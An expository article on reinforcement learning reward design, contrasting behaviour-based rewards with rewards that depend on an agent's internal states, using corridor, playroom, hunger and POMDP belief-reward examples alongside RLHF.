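# Reward functions that depend on an agent's internal states in reinforcement learning

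## Where does the reward come from in ordinary reinforcement learning?

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns by trial and error to maximize the total of a number called the reward. The system tries an action, receives a reward, and adjusts itself so that actions followed by high rewards become more likely, without being shown the right action. Engineers have used the method for programs that play chess and Go, for walking robots and, more recently, for language models. In most of this work, the reward depends on what the system does and what then happens in the world. A smaller line of research uses rewards that also depend on what happens inside the system, such as how badly it predicted the next observation, how confident it is in an answer, or what its neural network computed along the way. These designs depart from the ordinary setup, which has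 a fairly strict rule about where the reward comes from.

### The agent, the environment and the reward

In the field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning*, Sutton and Barto (2018) divide the problem into an *agent*, which learns and makes decisions, and an *environment*, which is everything else. At each step, the agent receives the *state* $s$, a description of its present situation, and picks an *action* $a$. The environment then returns a numerical reward and a new state. The agent's *policy* $\pi(a|s)$ is the probability that it picks action $a$ in state $s$. The *reward function* $R(s,a)$ gives the reward for taking action $a$ in state $s$, or the average reward if chance is involved.

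The state has to contain everything about the past that affects the future. A state that does this has the *Markov property*, and a problem built from such states is a Markov decision process. A Markov reward depends only on the latest step of the agent's *history*, which is the full record of its observations and actions.

Designers choose the reward function to specify what they want the agent to achieve. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, the third chapter of the textbook, gives two examples. A maze robot gets −1 for every step before it escapes, and a chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a draw. The chapter warns against also rewarding the chess program for capturing pieces, since it might then learn to capture pieces but lose the game. Abel and Herrmann's lecture slides, *Reinforcement Learning* (2025), give example values for such bonuses, with 0.1 for a pawn and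 0.5 for a queen, on top of the reward for winning. These bonuses can speed up learning, but they can also change which way of playing earns the most reward.

### A corridor with three rooms

Suppose an agent starts in the first of three rooms in a row and can go left or right. If it goes left in room 1, it hits a wall and stays there. Going right in room 3 takes it through the exit, which gives a reward of 10 and ends the episode. Every other move gives a reward of 0.

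The agent's objective is the *return*, the sum of all the rewards still to come, with later rewards counting for less:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

Here $R_{t+1}$ is the reward that follows the action at step $t$, and the discount $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1. With a discount of 0.9, an agent that walks straight out from room 1 collects rewards of 0, 0 and 10, so its return is 0.81 × 10 = 8.1. From room 2 the return is 9, and from room 3 it is 10.

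The *value* of a state, $v_\pi(s)$, is the return that an agent can expect from that state if it follows policy $\pi$. A different policy gives different values. An agent that tosses a coin at every step also gets out in the end, but later:

| Room | Reward for going right | Value if the agent always goes right | Value if the agent tosses a coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 8.1 | 4.29 |
| 2 | 0 | 9 | 5.24 |
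| 3 | 10 | 10 | 7.36 |

These values hang together through the *Bellman equation*. In words, the value of a state is the reward expected on the next step plus the discounted value of wherever that step leads, averaged over the actions the agent might take and the places it might land. In symbols:

$$v_\pi(s)=\sum_a \pi(a|s)\Big[R(s,a)+\gamma\sum_{s'}p(s'|s,a)\,v_\pi(s')\Big]$$

where $p(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$. The coin-tossing agent in room 2 goes left half the time, for 0 + 0.9 × 4.29, and right half the time, for 0 + 0.9 × 7.36. The average is 5.24, as in the table.

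The policy, the probabilities and the reward function on the right-hand side of the equation are given in advance, and only the values are unknown. If those inputs stay fixed and the discount is below 1, exactly one set of values satisfies the equation. The reward $R(s,a)$ depends only on the state and the action, not on the time or on how much the agent has learned. The coin-tosser and the agent that walks straight out choose their moves differently, but the same rewards apply to both. If the reward changed as the agent learned, the values that satisfy the equation would change too, which causes additional problems in training.

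### Which side of the line the reward is on

The line between agent and environment usually lies further in than a robot's casing or an animal's skin. The rule in *Finite Markov Decision Processes* is that whatever the agent cannot change at will belongs to the environment, so a robot's motors, joints and sensors are part of the environment, as are an animal's muscles and skeleton.

The same rule places the reward outside the agent. Sutton and Barto grant that a robot or an animal presumably computes its rewards inside its own body, but they still place the computation in the environment because it defines the task. An agent that could rewrite the definition would no longer face that task. The boundary between agent and environment depends on what the agent can control, not on what it knows. The corridor agent may know that the exit gives a reward of 10, but it cannot raise that reward to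 20 or add a reward in room 1.

Saying that "the environment computes the reward" means that the agent does not control the computation, which may still happen inside the organism. Barto, Singh and Lewis point out in *Intrinsically Motivated Machines* that an animal's reward signals all arise inside the animal, and one can redraw the usual diagram with the reward computed inside the organism without changing the mathematics. The textbook also allows a state to be partly mental, such as being unsure where an object is or having just been surprised.

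### Can a reward express any goal?

The use of a single number for every purpose rests on the *reward hypothesis*, a conjecture that whatever people mean by goals and purposes amounts to maximising the expected sum of a scalar signal. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022) traces the conjecture to Sutton. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (Abel, Dabney and colleagues, 2021) proved that some tasks cannot be expressed by any Markov reward. One such task is to always move in the same direction on a grid, whichever direction that is. A reward that makes the four single-direction policies equally good must also make the four directions equally good in each cell the agent can reach, so an agent that changes direction halfway does just as well.

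Bowling and colleagues worked out what conditions a goal must meet for the hypothesis to hold. They treat a goal as a set of preferences over histories, or over gambles between histories. If the preferences meet the four standard conditions of rational choice (completeness, transitivity, independence and continuity), then a utility function $u$ represents them, and a suitable reward always exists. The reward at each step is the amount by which that step raises the utility of the history so far. Computing this reward may require remembering the entire history. For a Markov reward, the preferences must meet a fifth condition. Roughly, when the same first step is added to the start of two histories, the strength of preference between them may shrink by a discount factor but may not change in any other way.

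Letting the reward depend on more of the history therefore overcomes the limit that Abel and colleagues found, though this has a drawback. The reward is still a function of what the agent observed and did. Neither paper deals with goals about the agent's internal states, such as the goal that it should believe what it says. Abel and colleagues leave for future work the question of whether reward can instil the right attributes of cognition, and not only of behaviour.

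### Value is not reward

People often mistake the value function for an internal reward because it is inside the agent. An agent seldom knows the true values, so "value function" usually means the agent's learned estimate of them. In the corridor, the agent might start with an estimate of 0 for every room. After each move, it replaces its estimate for the room it just left with the reward it received plus 0.9 times its estimate for the room it entered. On the first walk to the exit, only room 3's estimate changes, from 0 to 10. Room 2's estimate becomes 9 on the second walk, and room 1's becomes 8.1 on the third. The rewards were 0, 0 and 10 on every walk, so only the agent's estimates changed.

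The size of each correction has a name, the *temporal-difference error*:

$$\delta = R + \gamma V(\text{next state}) - V(\text{current state})$$

with $V$ for the estimate. As the agent leaves room 2 on its second walk, the reward is 0 and the error is 9. As it leaves room 3 on the same walk, the reward is 10 and the error is 0, because the estimate was already right. Sutton and Barto call this error a reinforcement signal, meaning that it directs the changes in the agent's policy and estimates, and they insist on keeping it apart from the reward. Neuroscientists once made the corresponding mistake about dopamine, which they took for the brain's reward signal. The short bursts of activity in dopamine neurons fit the error much better: they fade when an animal fully expects its reward.

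Values and errors are internal and steer learning, but both derive from the reward. If we removed the reward of 10 at the exit, the corridor agent's estimates would fall back to 0 over more walks. An agent can therefore have an elaborate value function and still have an ordinary reward.

### Networks and language models

With only three rooms, the policy and the value function can be stored in a table. For larger problems they are usually neural networks, which consist of many simple units. A unit multiplies each of its inputs by a *weight*, adds up the results and passes the sum through a fixed function. With inputs 1 and 0.5 and weights 2 and −1, the sum is 1.5, and the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, turns that into 0.82. That output is the unit's *activation*. Training changes the weights, which stay fixed once training stops, but the activations are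 computed again for each input.

Activations are hard to read directly, so researchers train a small classifier, called a *probe*, to read a concept from them. To build a probe for truth, for example, they run a network on many sentences already labelled true or false, record the activations at some layer, and fit a weighted sum that separates the two groups. The network's weights do not change. If the probe works well, the activations contain information about the concept, but the network may not use it.

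In a language model, the policy is the network that produces text. The state is the prompt plus the words so far, and the action is the next word (or, more coarsely, the whole reply). No formula exists for a good reply, so developers commonly use *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF). *Reinforcement Learning for Large Model* (2025) traces this approach to 2017 work that trained Atari-playing and robotic agents from people's choices between pairs of behaviours, and describes it in three steps. Developers first train the model on example replies. They then ask people which of two replies they prefer, and train a second network, the reward model, to predict those preferences. Finally, they train the language model to produce replies that the reward model scores highly.

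The reward model gives a prompt $x$ and a reply $y$ a score $r(x,y)$. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) gives the usual formula for tying scores to choices:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ is the logistic function again. If one reply scores a point more than the other, the formula predicts that people will prefer it about 73 per cent of the time. Developers may go back and refine the reward model with fresh comparisons as the language model improves, as *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) describes, so the reward function can change between rounds of training. What changes it is further human judgement about text.

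The score depends only on the prompt and the reply, so two language models with different weights and activations get the same score for the same reply to the same prompt. The last step of standard RLHF also includes a penalty that does depend on the model's internals. This penalty keeps the model close to a *frozen copy* of itself from the first step, a saved version whose weights no longer change. In practice, it compares the probabilities that the two versions assign to the reply, so two models that wrote identical text can incur different penalties.

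For some tasks, a program can check the result, so no model of human preference is needed. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) count *reinforcement learning from verifiable rewards* (RLVR) among the recent extensions of RLHF. In the simplest case, the model works on a mathematics problem with a known answer, and the checker gives a reward of 1 if the final answer matches and 0 if it does not. For code, the checker runs a set of tests. A model that guesses the right answer gets the same reward as one that derives it.

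## When does a reward depend on an agent's internal state?

To reward a sound derivation more than a lucky guess, a reward function needs some input besides the final answer. This could be the model's written working or something internal, such as its confidence. The two are harder to distinguish than they seem, because an agent's internal state comes almost entirely from its history.

### Two kinds of reward function

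Let $h$ be the agent's history, $s$ the state of the world outside the agent, and $z$ the agent's internal state, which takes in its weights, activations, beliefs and output probabilities. A *behaviour-based reward* needs only the first two:

$$R(h,s)$$

An *internal-state reward* needs the third as well:

$$R(h,s,z)$$

For a reward to depend on an agent's internal state, there must also be some history and some state of the world for which two internal states give different rewards.

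The state $s$ now includes more than the description the agent receives at each step, but it must exclude the learning system. Everitt, Hutter and colleagues (2021) remark in *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* that for an agent operating in the real world, it may be useful to let the state be that of the whole universe. That state would include the computer the agent runs on, and therefore the agent's weights. Every reward would then be a function of $s$, so there would be no distinction between rewards that depend only on $s$ and rewards that also depend on the agent's internal state.

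The name *behaviorist* for rewards of the form $R(h,s)$ comes from Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of future AI that would work like the human brain. *“Behaviorist” RL reward functions lead to scheming* (Byrnes, 2025) defines a behaviorist reward as one that "depends only on externally-visible actions, behaviors, and/or the state of the world". Byrnes took the word from behaviorism, a school of psychology of the early and middle twentieth century. In his description, which he admits is a slight caricature, behaviorists refused to discuss thoughts and feelings and studied only what animals visibly do. He counts almost every reward function in the literature as behaviorist, including game scores and the reward models of RLHF.

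Byrnes calls the other kind "non-behaviorist" or, in *Self-dialogue* (2025) and *Reward Function Design* (2025), "interpretability-based", after the methods researchers use to read what a neural network represents. "Interpretability-based" is narrower than $R(h,s,z)$, because a reward can depend on the probability a model gave to its own answer, which can be computed without interpreting any activations.

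### Two agents with one history

A reward depends on internal state if it can differ between two agents that have the same lifetime history and are in the same world, but have different internals. *Reward Function Design* describes a possible human example. Someone you look up to makes a puzzling remark, and an hour later you realize it was praise. Byrnes thinks that the brain produces a reward at that moment, although nothing new has happened in the room. On his account, a second listener who heard the same remark, and has seen and done exactly the same things since, would not get that reward if they still hadn't worked out what the remark meant. His account of the brain is a hypothesis, but the same test applies to any reward function.

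Two agents can take the same actions and share a history even if they differ in architecture, initial weights or learning speed.

Consider two agents in the three-room corridor. Each keeps an estimate of the probability that going right from room 1 leads to room 2, and each starts with an estimate of 0.5. Both walk straight to the exit. After this first success, agent A raises its estimate all the way to 1, while the more cautious agent B goes only half of the remaining distance, to 0.75. On their second walk, both go right from room 1 again, and three possible rewards come out as follows:

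- The exit pays 10 to both agents.
- A bonus of 1 divided by the number of visits to room 2 pays ½ to both, since each is there for the second time.
- A bonus for surprise, equal to 1 minus the agent's estimate, pays 0 to A and 0.25 to B.

Only the bonus for surprise depends on internal state. The test uses *lifetime* history because two agents with the same current walk but different pasts could earn different visit bonuses. If the test compared only the current walk, that difference would wrongly seem to come from the agents' internal states.

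### Could the history do the same job?

There is a good objection to all this. If a learning algorithm involves no chance, the agent's internal state follows from where it started and what has happened to it since:

$$z = f(z_0, h)$$

Here $z_0$ stands for the initial weights and $f$ for the whole learning procedure. Substituting this into the reward gives

$$R(h,s,z) = R\big(h,s,f(z_0,h)\big) = R'(h,s)$$

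and $R'$ has no $z$ in it. Any internal-state reward would then be a behaviour-based reward that someone has written in a roundabout way.

For a single agent, the objection is right. Agent B halves the gap between its estimate and 1 after every success, so after $k$ successes its estimate is $1-0.5^{k+1}$. Its bonus for surprise is therefore $0.5^{k+1}$, which depends only on the number of successes. If the designer computed the bonus from this count instead of from B's estimate, B would receive the same rewards at every step and learn exactly the same things. Nobody could tell from a record of B's training which rule the designer had used.

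If the designer applies the formula to A, it gives A a bonus of 0.25 on the second walk, even though A predicted the outcome with certainty and was not surprised. The formula has B's learning rate built in, so it rewards every agent for the surprise B would have had. The original rule, 1 minus the agent's own estimate, gives both agents the right bonus. Rewriting that rule as a function of history would require a separate formula for A, for B, and for every other architecture or set of initial weights.

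The rewriting is harder still when a learning system uses random numbers internally, as many do, for example to set the initial weights or to add noise to activations. These numbers are neither observations nor actions, so they are not part of the history, and two runs of the same program with the same history can end up with different internal states. A designer can still do the rewriting by also fixing the random seed (the number from which a program generates all its random draws), but then the formula holds for only one run. It also fails if an engineer edits the weights during training, since the edit changes $z$ but not $h$.

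For a large network, $f$ is the entire training process, so it has no simple formula like $0.5^{k+1}$. The only general way to compute $R'$ is to train a second copy of the learner on the same history and inspect its internal state. Rewriting the reward as $R'$ therefore moves the learner's internals into the reward function, which has to repeat the same computation.

### A critic inside the organism

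Psychologists and roboticists have long discussed rewards that come from inside, but their vocabulary does not match this test. In *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*, Singh, Barto and Chentanez (2004) start from the usual diagram, in which the environment contains a *critic* that evaluates what the agent does and sends it rewards. They then divide the environment into an external environment, which is the world beyond the body, and an internal environment, which lies within the body and contains the critic. The internal environment receives sensations from the external environment and gives the agent its states and rewards. It also turns the agent's decisions into actions. The agent and the internal environment together make up the "organism".

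The split in the diagram reflects Sutton and Barto's point that an animal computes its rewards inside its body. The critic monitors things there such as blood sugar, memories and accumulated knowledge. Even a pat on the head is only a stimulus until the critic converts it into a reward. A robot with an ordinary task reward fits the diagram as well as a curious one, so the critic's position doesn't show what the reward depends on.

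Barto (2012), in *Intrinsic Motivation and Reinforcement Learning*, defines the agent as only the component that learns from reward. The agent's environment can therefore include a robot's memories, beliefs, current policy, value function and model of the world, all of which may influence the reward. In his notation, an internal-state reward is still an ordinary function of the environment's state, because $z$ is part of that state. This is mathematically consistent, but it doesn't distinguish a reward for being well fed from a reward for being surprised. Barto makes that distinction in words, calling memories, beliefs and knowledge the "informational" aspects of the internal environment and features such as blood sugar the "vegetative" ones. The informational aspects nearly match $z$, except that they include exact memories of past events, which add nothing to $h$.

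The reward that Singh and colleagues actually built depends on informational state. They simulated a playroom with a light switch, a ball, a bell, blocks that turn music on and off, and a toy monkey. The agent learns reusable skills, such as turning on the light, together with a model of where each skill leads. When the light or the sound changes, the critic pays a bonus of

$$\tau\,[1-P(s'|s)]$$

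where $P(s'|s)$ is the probability that the skill's model gave to the outcome and $\tau$ is a constant. This is the corridor's bonus for surprise with a scaling factor, and it gives the same verdict: two agents with the same history and different learning rates would have different models and earn different bonuses. The bonus shrinks as the model improves, and the agent moves on to harder things. The monkey cries out only if the bell rings while the room is dark and the music is on, which takes a sequence of 14 steps. Over 100 repetitions, an agent with the bonus learned to produce the cry more easily than one that had only a reward for the cry itself.

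### Intrinsic and extrinsic

Psychologists call behaviour *intrinsically motivated* when a person does something because it is interesting or enjoyable, and *extrinsically motivated* when the person does it for a separate outcome, such as a prize. Barto explains why these two kinds of motivation don't correspond to the two halves of the diagram. Water is a standard external reward, but how rewarding it is depends on thirst, and objects in the world trigger curiosity, a standard intrinsic motive.

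Barto concludes that extrinsic and intrinsic rewards lie on a continuum, with no sharp line between them. He draws on computer experiments in which he, Singh and Lewis searched many possible reward functions and scored each by how well the agents that learned from it did on a separate measure of evolutionary fitness. Rewarding exploration as well as eating could produce fitter agents than rewarding eating alone. In his view, extrinsic rewards have a short and reliable connection to survival and reproduction, while intrinsic rewards have a long and uncertain one. This distinction is about what a reward is good for, so a reward for play could be intrinsic even if it depended only on the animal's outward movements.

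Aubret, Matignon and Hassas (2023), in *An Information-Theoretic Perspective on Intrinsic Motivation in Reinforcement Learning*, come closer to the test by describing an extrinsic reward as a static function that does not depend on the agent's previous experience. A visit count depends on previous experience, so it is not extrinsic by their description, but two agents with the same history still get the same count. *Intrinsic Rewards for Maintenance, Approach, Avoidance, and Achievement Goal Types* likewise describes an intrinsic reward as a function of the states, actions or events that the agent has experienced, so the reward could depend only on the agent's history.

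The use of "intrinsic" varies most for bodily needs. *Intrinsic Motivations Drive Learning of Eye Movements* classes food and the avoidance of pain as extrinsic, while *Reinforcement Learning Approaches in Social Robotics* discusses a robot's internal needs as part of intrinsic motivation. In most of these senses, "intrinsic" includes rewards unrelated to what the learner has represented or predicted, so the label doesn't establish whether a reward depends on the agent's internal state.

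### Hunger

Hunger is the natural example of a reward that depends on an internal state, and Keramati and Gutkin (2014), in *Homeostatic reinforcement learning for integrating reward collection and physiological stability*, give it a precise form. They describe the body by a list of variables $b_1, b_2, \dots$, such as glucose level and temperature, each with an ideal value $b_i^*$. The *drive* measures how far the body is from its ideal:

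$$D(b)=\sqrt[m]{\sum_i |b_i^*-b_i|^{\,n}}$$

If an outcome changes the body by $k$, its reward is the amount by which it reduces the drive:

$$r = D(b)-D(b+k)$$

The constants $m$ and $n$ set how steeply the drive grows with distance from the ideal. With a single variable and $n=4$, $m=2$, the drive is the square of that distance. Suppose a meal adds 2 units of glucose. For an animal that is 4 units short, the drive falls from 16 to 4, so the reward is 12. The reward is 4 for an animal that is 2 units short, and −4 for one already at its ideal level. The same meal is therefore more rewarding to a hungrier animal, and overeating is punished.

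Keramati and Gutkin prove that, if an animal discounts later rewards, the behaviour that maximises its discounted reward also minimises the discounted sum of its drive. Without discounting, the proof fails because the rewards along any path add up to the drive at the start minus the drive at the end. A path that nearly starves the animal would then earn as much reward as a safe path that ends in the same state.

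This reward is behaviour-based because two animals with the same body state that eat the same meal get the same reward, whatever they believe or expect. Blood sugar is internal to the animal but external to the learner, so it belongs to $s$. *Modeling long-term nutritional behaviors using deep homeostatic reinforcement learning* also treats the body's dynamics as part of the agent's environment.

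Expectations can still affect what an animal does even if its reward doesn't depend on them. In an experiment that Keramati and Gutkin discuss, animals received a daily injection of ethanol, which lowers body temperature, after a distinctive cue. Over eight days the drop in temperature gradually disappeared. On the ninth day the animals received the cue without the ethanol, and their temperature rose above normal. A simulated agent whose reward depended only on its temperature also learned to warm up in response to the cue. Its policy encoded what it had learned about the cue.

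A meal takes time to digest, and Keramati and Gutkin suggest that the brain estimates its effect on the body from taste and other sensations in the mouth. If each animal learns its own estimate, the reward for eating would depend on internal state, because two animals with the same history could estimate the same mouthful differently. The reward would not depend on internal state if the estimate is innate and identical in every animal.

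### Other borderline cases

| Reward | What it depends on | Can two agents with the same history in the same world get different rewards? |
|---|---|---|
| Drive reduction, as in hunger | The body, which is part of $s$ | No |
| Exact visit count | $h$ | No |
| Reward machine | $h$ | No |
| Grade for a written chain of thought | The text, which is part of $h$ | No |
| Prediction error | The learner's predictions | Yes |
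| Probability that the learner gave to its own words | The learner's outputs before it picks a word | Yes |
| Probe on the learner | The learner's activations | Yes |
| The same probe on a frozen copy | The text, run through a fixed network | No |

Byrnes gives "curiosity" and "novelty" rewards as his example of non-behaviorist rewards, but by this test not all of these rewards depend on the agent's internal state. A novelty bonus based on exact visit counts depends only on where the agent has been. It becomes an internal-state reward when a learned model judges which situations are similar enough to count as the same.

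A *reward machine* is a small automaton that tracks progress through a task and sets the reward accordingly. In the corridor, it could use one bit of memory to give a reward of 10 at the exit only if the agent had first bumped into the wall in room 1. A reward machine that stores the first move can also easily express the task of always moving in the same direction, which Abel and colleagues showed a Markov reward cannot express. In both cases the memory is part of the reward function, so every agent that makes the same moves gets the same reward.

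A *chain of thought* is the text in which a language model works through a problem before it answers. Although people often call this text the model's thinking, the words in it are actions and belong to the history, because the model produces them one at a time, just as it produces its answer. Two models that write the same chain of thought therefore get the same grade for it, even if one of them actually reached its answer another way. If the history included only what the user sees, a hidden chain of thought would count as internal. For training, it makes sense to include hidden text in the history, because the developers can read it too.

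Token probabilities are internal in a weaker sense than activations. Suppose two models write the same reply, but one gave it a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.2. A reward for confidence would differ between them, as would the RLHF penalty for drifting away from a frozen copy. But an outsider could estimate these probabilities without inspecting either network, by giving each model the same prompt many times and counting the replies. The probabilities describe how a model would behave over many trials, not just the one recorded in $h$. A probe on activations can detect differences that these probabilities don't show, since two networks can give every reply the same probability and compute it in different ways.

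A prediction-error bonus is an internal-state reward only if the predictor counts as part of the learning system. A designer can instead put the predictor in a separate network from the policy, with its own starting weights and random seed, and treat it as part of the reward function. The history then determines the predictions, so two policies with the same history earn the same bonus, which is technically a behaviour-based reward that depends on the whole history. Counting the predictor as part of the learning system fits the purpose of the bonus better, since the designer wants to reward an agent for finding what it has yet to learn. The question hardly arises in the playroom, because the agent plans its actions with the same models that determine its bonus.

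When the reward comes from a probe on the frozen copy's activations, it does not depend on the learner's internal state. The designer runs the learner's text through the copy, and the probe scores the resulting activations. The copy and the probe together form a fixed function from text to a number, much like a reward model, so the learner can change its score only by writing different text. If the designer instead replaces the copy every thousand steps with the learner's latest weights, two learners with the same history will supply different copies, and the reward will depend on the learner's internal state, with a delay.

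## How can an agent be rewarded for what it believes?

Beliefs are the easiest internal states to treat mathematically in a reward function, because a belief is a list of probabilities and Bayes' rule determines how it should change with each observation.

### Beliefs about a hidden state

In the corridor, the agent always knew which room it was in. In a *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), the agent no longer sees the state $s$. It receives only an observation $o$, which depends on the state but may be misleading. The agent therefore keeps a *belief state* $b$, which gives a probability $b(s)$ to every state the world might be in. After taking action $a$ and observing $o$, it updates the belief:

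$$b'(s')=\frac{O(o|s',a)\,\sum_s T(s'|s,a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o|a,b)}$$

Here $T(s'|s,a)$ is the probability that action $a$ takes the world from $s$ to $s'$, and $O(o|s',a)$ is the probability of observing $o$ in the new state. The sum uses the old belief to predict the probability of $s'$ after the action, multiplying by $O$ gives more weight to states that make the observation likely, and the denominator makes the probabilities add up to 1.

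Suppose a person is in one of two rooms and stays there. A robot uses a camera that identifies the right room 80 per cent of the time. The robot starts with a probability of 0.5 that the person is in room 1. If the camera indicates room 1, the probability rises to 0.8. A second reading of room 1 raises it to 0.94, but a reading of room 2 cancels out the first and returns it to 0.5.

The belief contains everything in the history that helps to predict the state, so a planner can treat the belief itself as the state of the problem. In an ordinary POMDP, the reward for a belief is the average of the rewards for the states:

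$$\rho(b,a)=\sum_s b(s)\,R(s,a)$$

### A reward for knowing

Araya-López, Buffet and colleagues, in *A POMDP Extension with Belief-dependent Rewards* (2010), removed this restriction. In their *ρ-POMDP*, the designer can choose $\rho(b,a)$ freely, and a common choice is negative entropy:

$$-H(b)=\sum_s b(s)\log_2 b(s)$$

The entropy $H$ measures uncertainty in bits. With two rooms, negative entropy is 0 when the robot is certain of either room, −0.72 when it gives one of them a probability of 0.8, and −1 when it gives each a probability of 0.5.

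No reward on states can reproduce these numbers. For a given action, let the reward be $r_1$ if the person is in room 1 and $r_2$ if the person is in room 2. A robot that gives room 1 a probability of $p$ expects

$$p\,r_1+(1-p)\,r_2$$

which is a straight line in $p$. To match negative entropy at $p=1$, $r_1$ must be 0. To match it at $p=0$, $r_2$ must be 0 too. The expected reward is then 0 at every belief, including $p=0.5$, where negative entropy is −1.

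The robot's goal is to know which room the person is in, whichever room that is. Araya-López and colleagues give the example of a searcher who works out where an object is without seeing it, by visiting every other place it could be. Another searcher could stand in the same spot, with the object in the same place, and not know where it is. A designer could distinguish the two by including the whole history in the state, but the number of possible histories grows very quickly.

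Araya-López and colleagues defend rewarding information itself on the grounds that designers sometimes separate the search for information from its use. Satsangi, Whiteson and colleagues (2020), in *Exploiting Submodular Value Functions for Scaling Up Active Perception*, add that someone outside the model may make the eventual decision. For example, a surveillance system can detect suspicious activity while its human operators decide how to respond, and its designer may have no good model of what they will do. The opposing view is that information is always a means to something else, so a well-specified problem should reward whatever the information is for. This view fits medical diagnosis, where we can reward the doctor for a correct final diagnosis and penalize each test.

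A reward based on a robot's own belief passes the test for an internal-state reward, because two robots with the same history can disagree about the room if they started with different probabilities or different estimates of the camera's reliability. In most planning work, however, the designer supplies the starting belief and the sensor model, so the reward fails the test because anyone with the robot's log could compute it.

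### Why planners want the reward to be convex

Even with two rooms there are infinitely many possible beliefs, so a planner can't store a value for each one in a table. In an ordinary POMDP, it can store a set of straight lines instead. Suppose that searching the right room earns a reward of 10 and searching the wrong one earns 0. The plan "search room 1" has an expected return of $10p$, and "search room 2" has $10(1-p)$. The robot picks whichever is higher, so its value function is V-shaped, with a low point of 5 at $p=0.5$. Longer plans also have expected returns that are linear in the belief, so the value function is still the upper edge of a set of lines (or planes, when there are more than two states).

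An upper edge of this kind is always *convex*, meaning that a straight line between two points on the graph never passes below the graph. Negative entropy is also convex, since it is highest where the agent is certain of the state and dips between those points. Araya-López and colleagues proved that if the belief reward is convex and the planner starts from a convex value function, such as one that is 0 everywhere, the value function stays convex at every step of the calculation.

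Negative entropy is a smooth curve, so a finite set of lines can only approximate it. The planner uses tangents, which touch a convex curve at one point and never rise above it. The highest tangent at each belief gives a slight underestimate of the reward, and adding tangents reduces the error. If the reward is never off by more than $\varepsilon$, exact planning with the approximation gives values off by at most $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$, or $10\varepsilon$ when the discount $\gamma$ is 0.9. The slope of negative entropy becomes infinite at certainty, so the usual proof that such errors are bounded does not apply, and Araya-López and colleagues proved the bound under a weaker condition. The method also takes more computation, because an exact planner generates extra lines at each step in proportion to the number of tangents.

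Planners that sample possible futures don't need to approximate the reward with lines. *Monte Carlo Information-Oriented Planning* (2021) adapts Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many futures, focusing on the promising ones, to ρ-POMDPs. It includes a proof that one of its planners converges.

### Paying the agent to bet

An agent can also be rewarded for what it believes through a reward defined on states. Satsangi, Whiteson and Spaan examine one such framework, the *POMDP with information rewards* (POMDP-IR), in *An Analysis of Piecewise-Linear and Convex Value Functions for Active Perception POMDPs*. Spaan had earlier designed the framework with other colleagues. At each step, the agent takes a normal action, such as turning on a camera, and also guesses the hidden state. The guess doesn't affect the world or what the agent observes next. In the simplest version, a correct guess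 earns a reward of 1 and a wrong guess earns 0.

A robot that gives room 1 a probability of 0.8 guesses room 1 and expects a reward of 0.8. At 0.5, it expects 0.5 whichever room it guesses. Its expected reward is the larger of $p$ and $1-p$, which is convex and highest when the robot is certain, even though the reward depends only on the guess and the true room. This is consistent with the linearity proof, which held the action fixed. The expected reward for each guess is linear in $p$, and it becomes convex when the robot can choose the better guess.

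Satsangi and colleagues proved that the two frameworks are equivalent whenever the belief reward is piecewise linear. Each linear piece becomes a bet, whose reward in each state is the height of the line where the agent is certain of that state. For example, the tangents to negative entropy, measured in bits, at $p=0.3$ and $p=0.7$ give two bets, each with a reward of $-0.51$ for a correct guess and $-1.74$ for a wrong one. At $p=0.7$ the robot's expected reward is $-0.88$, exactly the negative entropy there. Two bets give only a rough approximation, because the expected reward is $-1.13$ instead of $-1$ at $p=0.5$, and $-0.51$ instead of $0$ when the robot is certain.

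The proof works backwards from the last step. A guess affects only its own payoff, so the agent should always make the guess with the highest expected payoff, which equals $\rho(b)$. The normal actions lead to the same beliefs with the same probabilities in both problems, so if the values agree with $t-1$ steps to go, they also agree with $t$ steps to go.

We can reproduce negative entropy exactly by letting the agent report any probabilities over states and rewarding it with the logarithm of the probability it gave to the true state. Its best policy is to report its actual belief $b$, and its expected reward is then $-H(b)$.

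A planner can calculate the expected reward for a guess from the belief alone. Rewarding the agent for actual guesses during training, though, requires someone to find out which room the person was in. The advantage is that the reward is behaviour-based, since the guess is an outward action.

Satsangi and colleagues tested planning for belief rewards on data from a network of cameras in a shopping mall. The agent can process only some of the cameras at each step, and the number of possible combinations grows quickly. For example, there are 120 ways to choose 3 cameras out of 10. The planner in their later paper selects cameras one at a time, always adding the one that raises the value most. It did better than a planner that looked only one step ahead, and nearly matched existing planners that search all the combinations, with a fraction of the computation.

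### Confidence, accuracy and information gain

Negative entropy pays for confidence, whether or not the belief is correct. A bet pays for accuracy. *Information gain* is the reduction in uncertainty from one step to the next. Zhitnikov, Sztyglic and Indelman (2023), in *No Compromise in Solution Quality*, describe it as a widely used reward based on the difference between the entropies of two consecutive beliefs. With the two-room robot starting at 0.5, one camera reading gives these rewards, in bits:

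| Reward | Camera names the right room | Camera names the wrong room |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence, $-H(b)$ | −0.72 | −0.72 |
| Accuracy, log of the probability given to the true room | −0.32 | −2.32 |
| Information gain, $H(\text{old})-H(\text{new})$ | 0.28 | 0.28 |

If the camera is right 80 per cent of the time, the accuracy reward averages −0.72, the same as the confidence reward. The equivalence between belief rewards and bets relies on this match, because the expected payoff of each bet is calculated from the agent's own belief. A broken camera might be right only half the time while the robot still trusts it at 80 per cent. The confidence reward would then stay at −0.72, but the accuracy reward would fall to an average of −1.32, below the −1 the robot would have scored by ignoring the camera.

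The philosopher Jennifer Nagel (2023), in *Natural curiosity*, treats knowledge as a state that an agent can have only toward truths. She warns that scientists who write of detecting levels of knowledge in the brain may be confusing knowledge with its markers. Low entropy is a marker in this sense, because it depends only on the belief, not on whether the belief is true. The same distinction matters when developers reward language models for confidence in their own answers.

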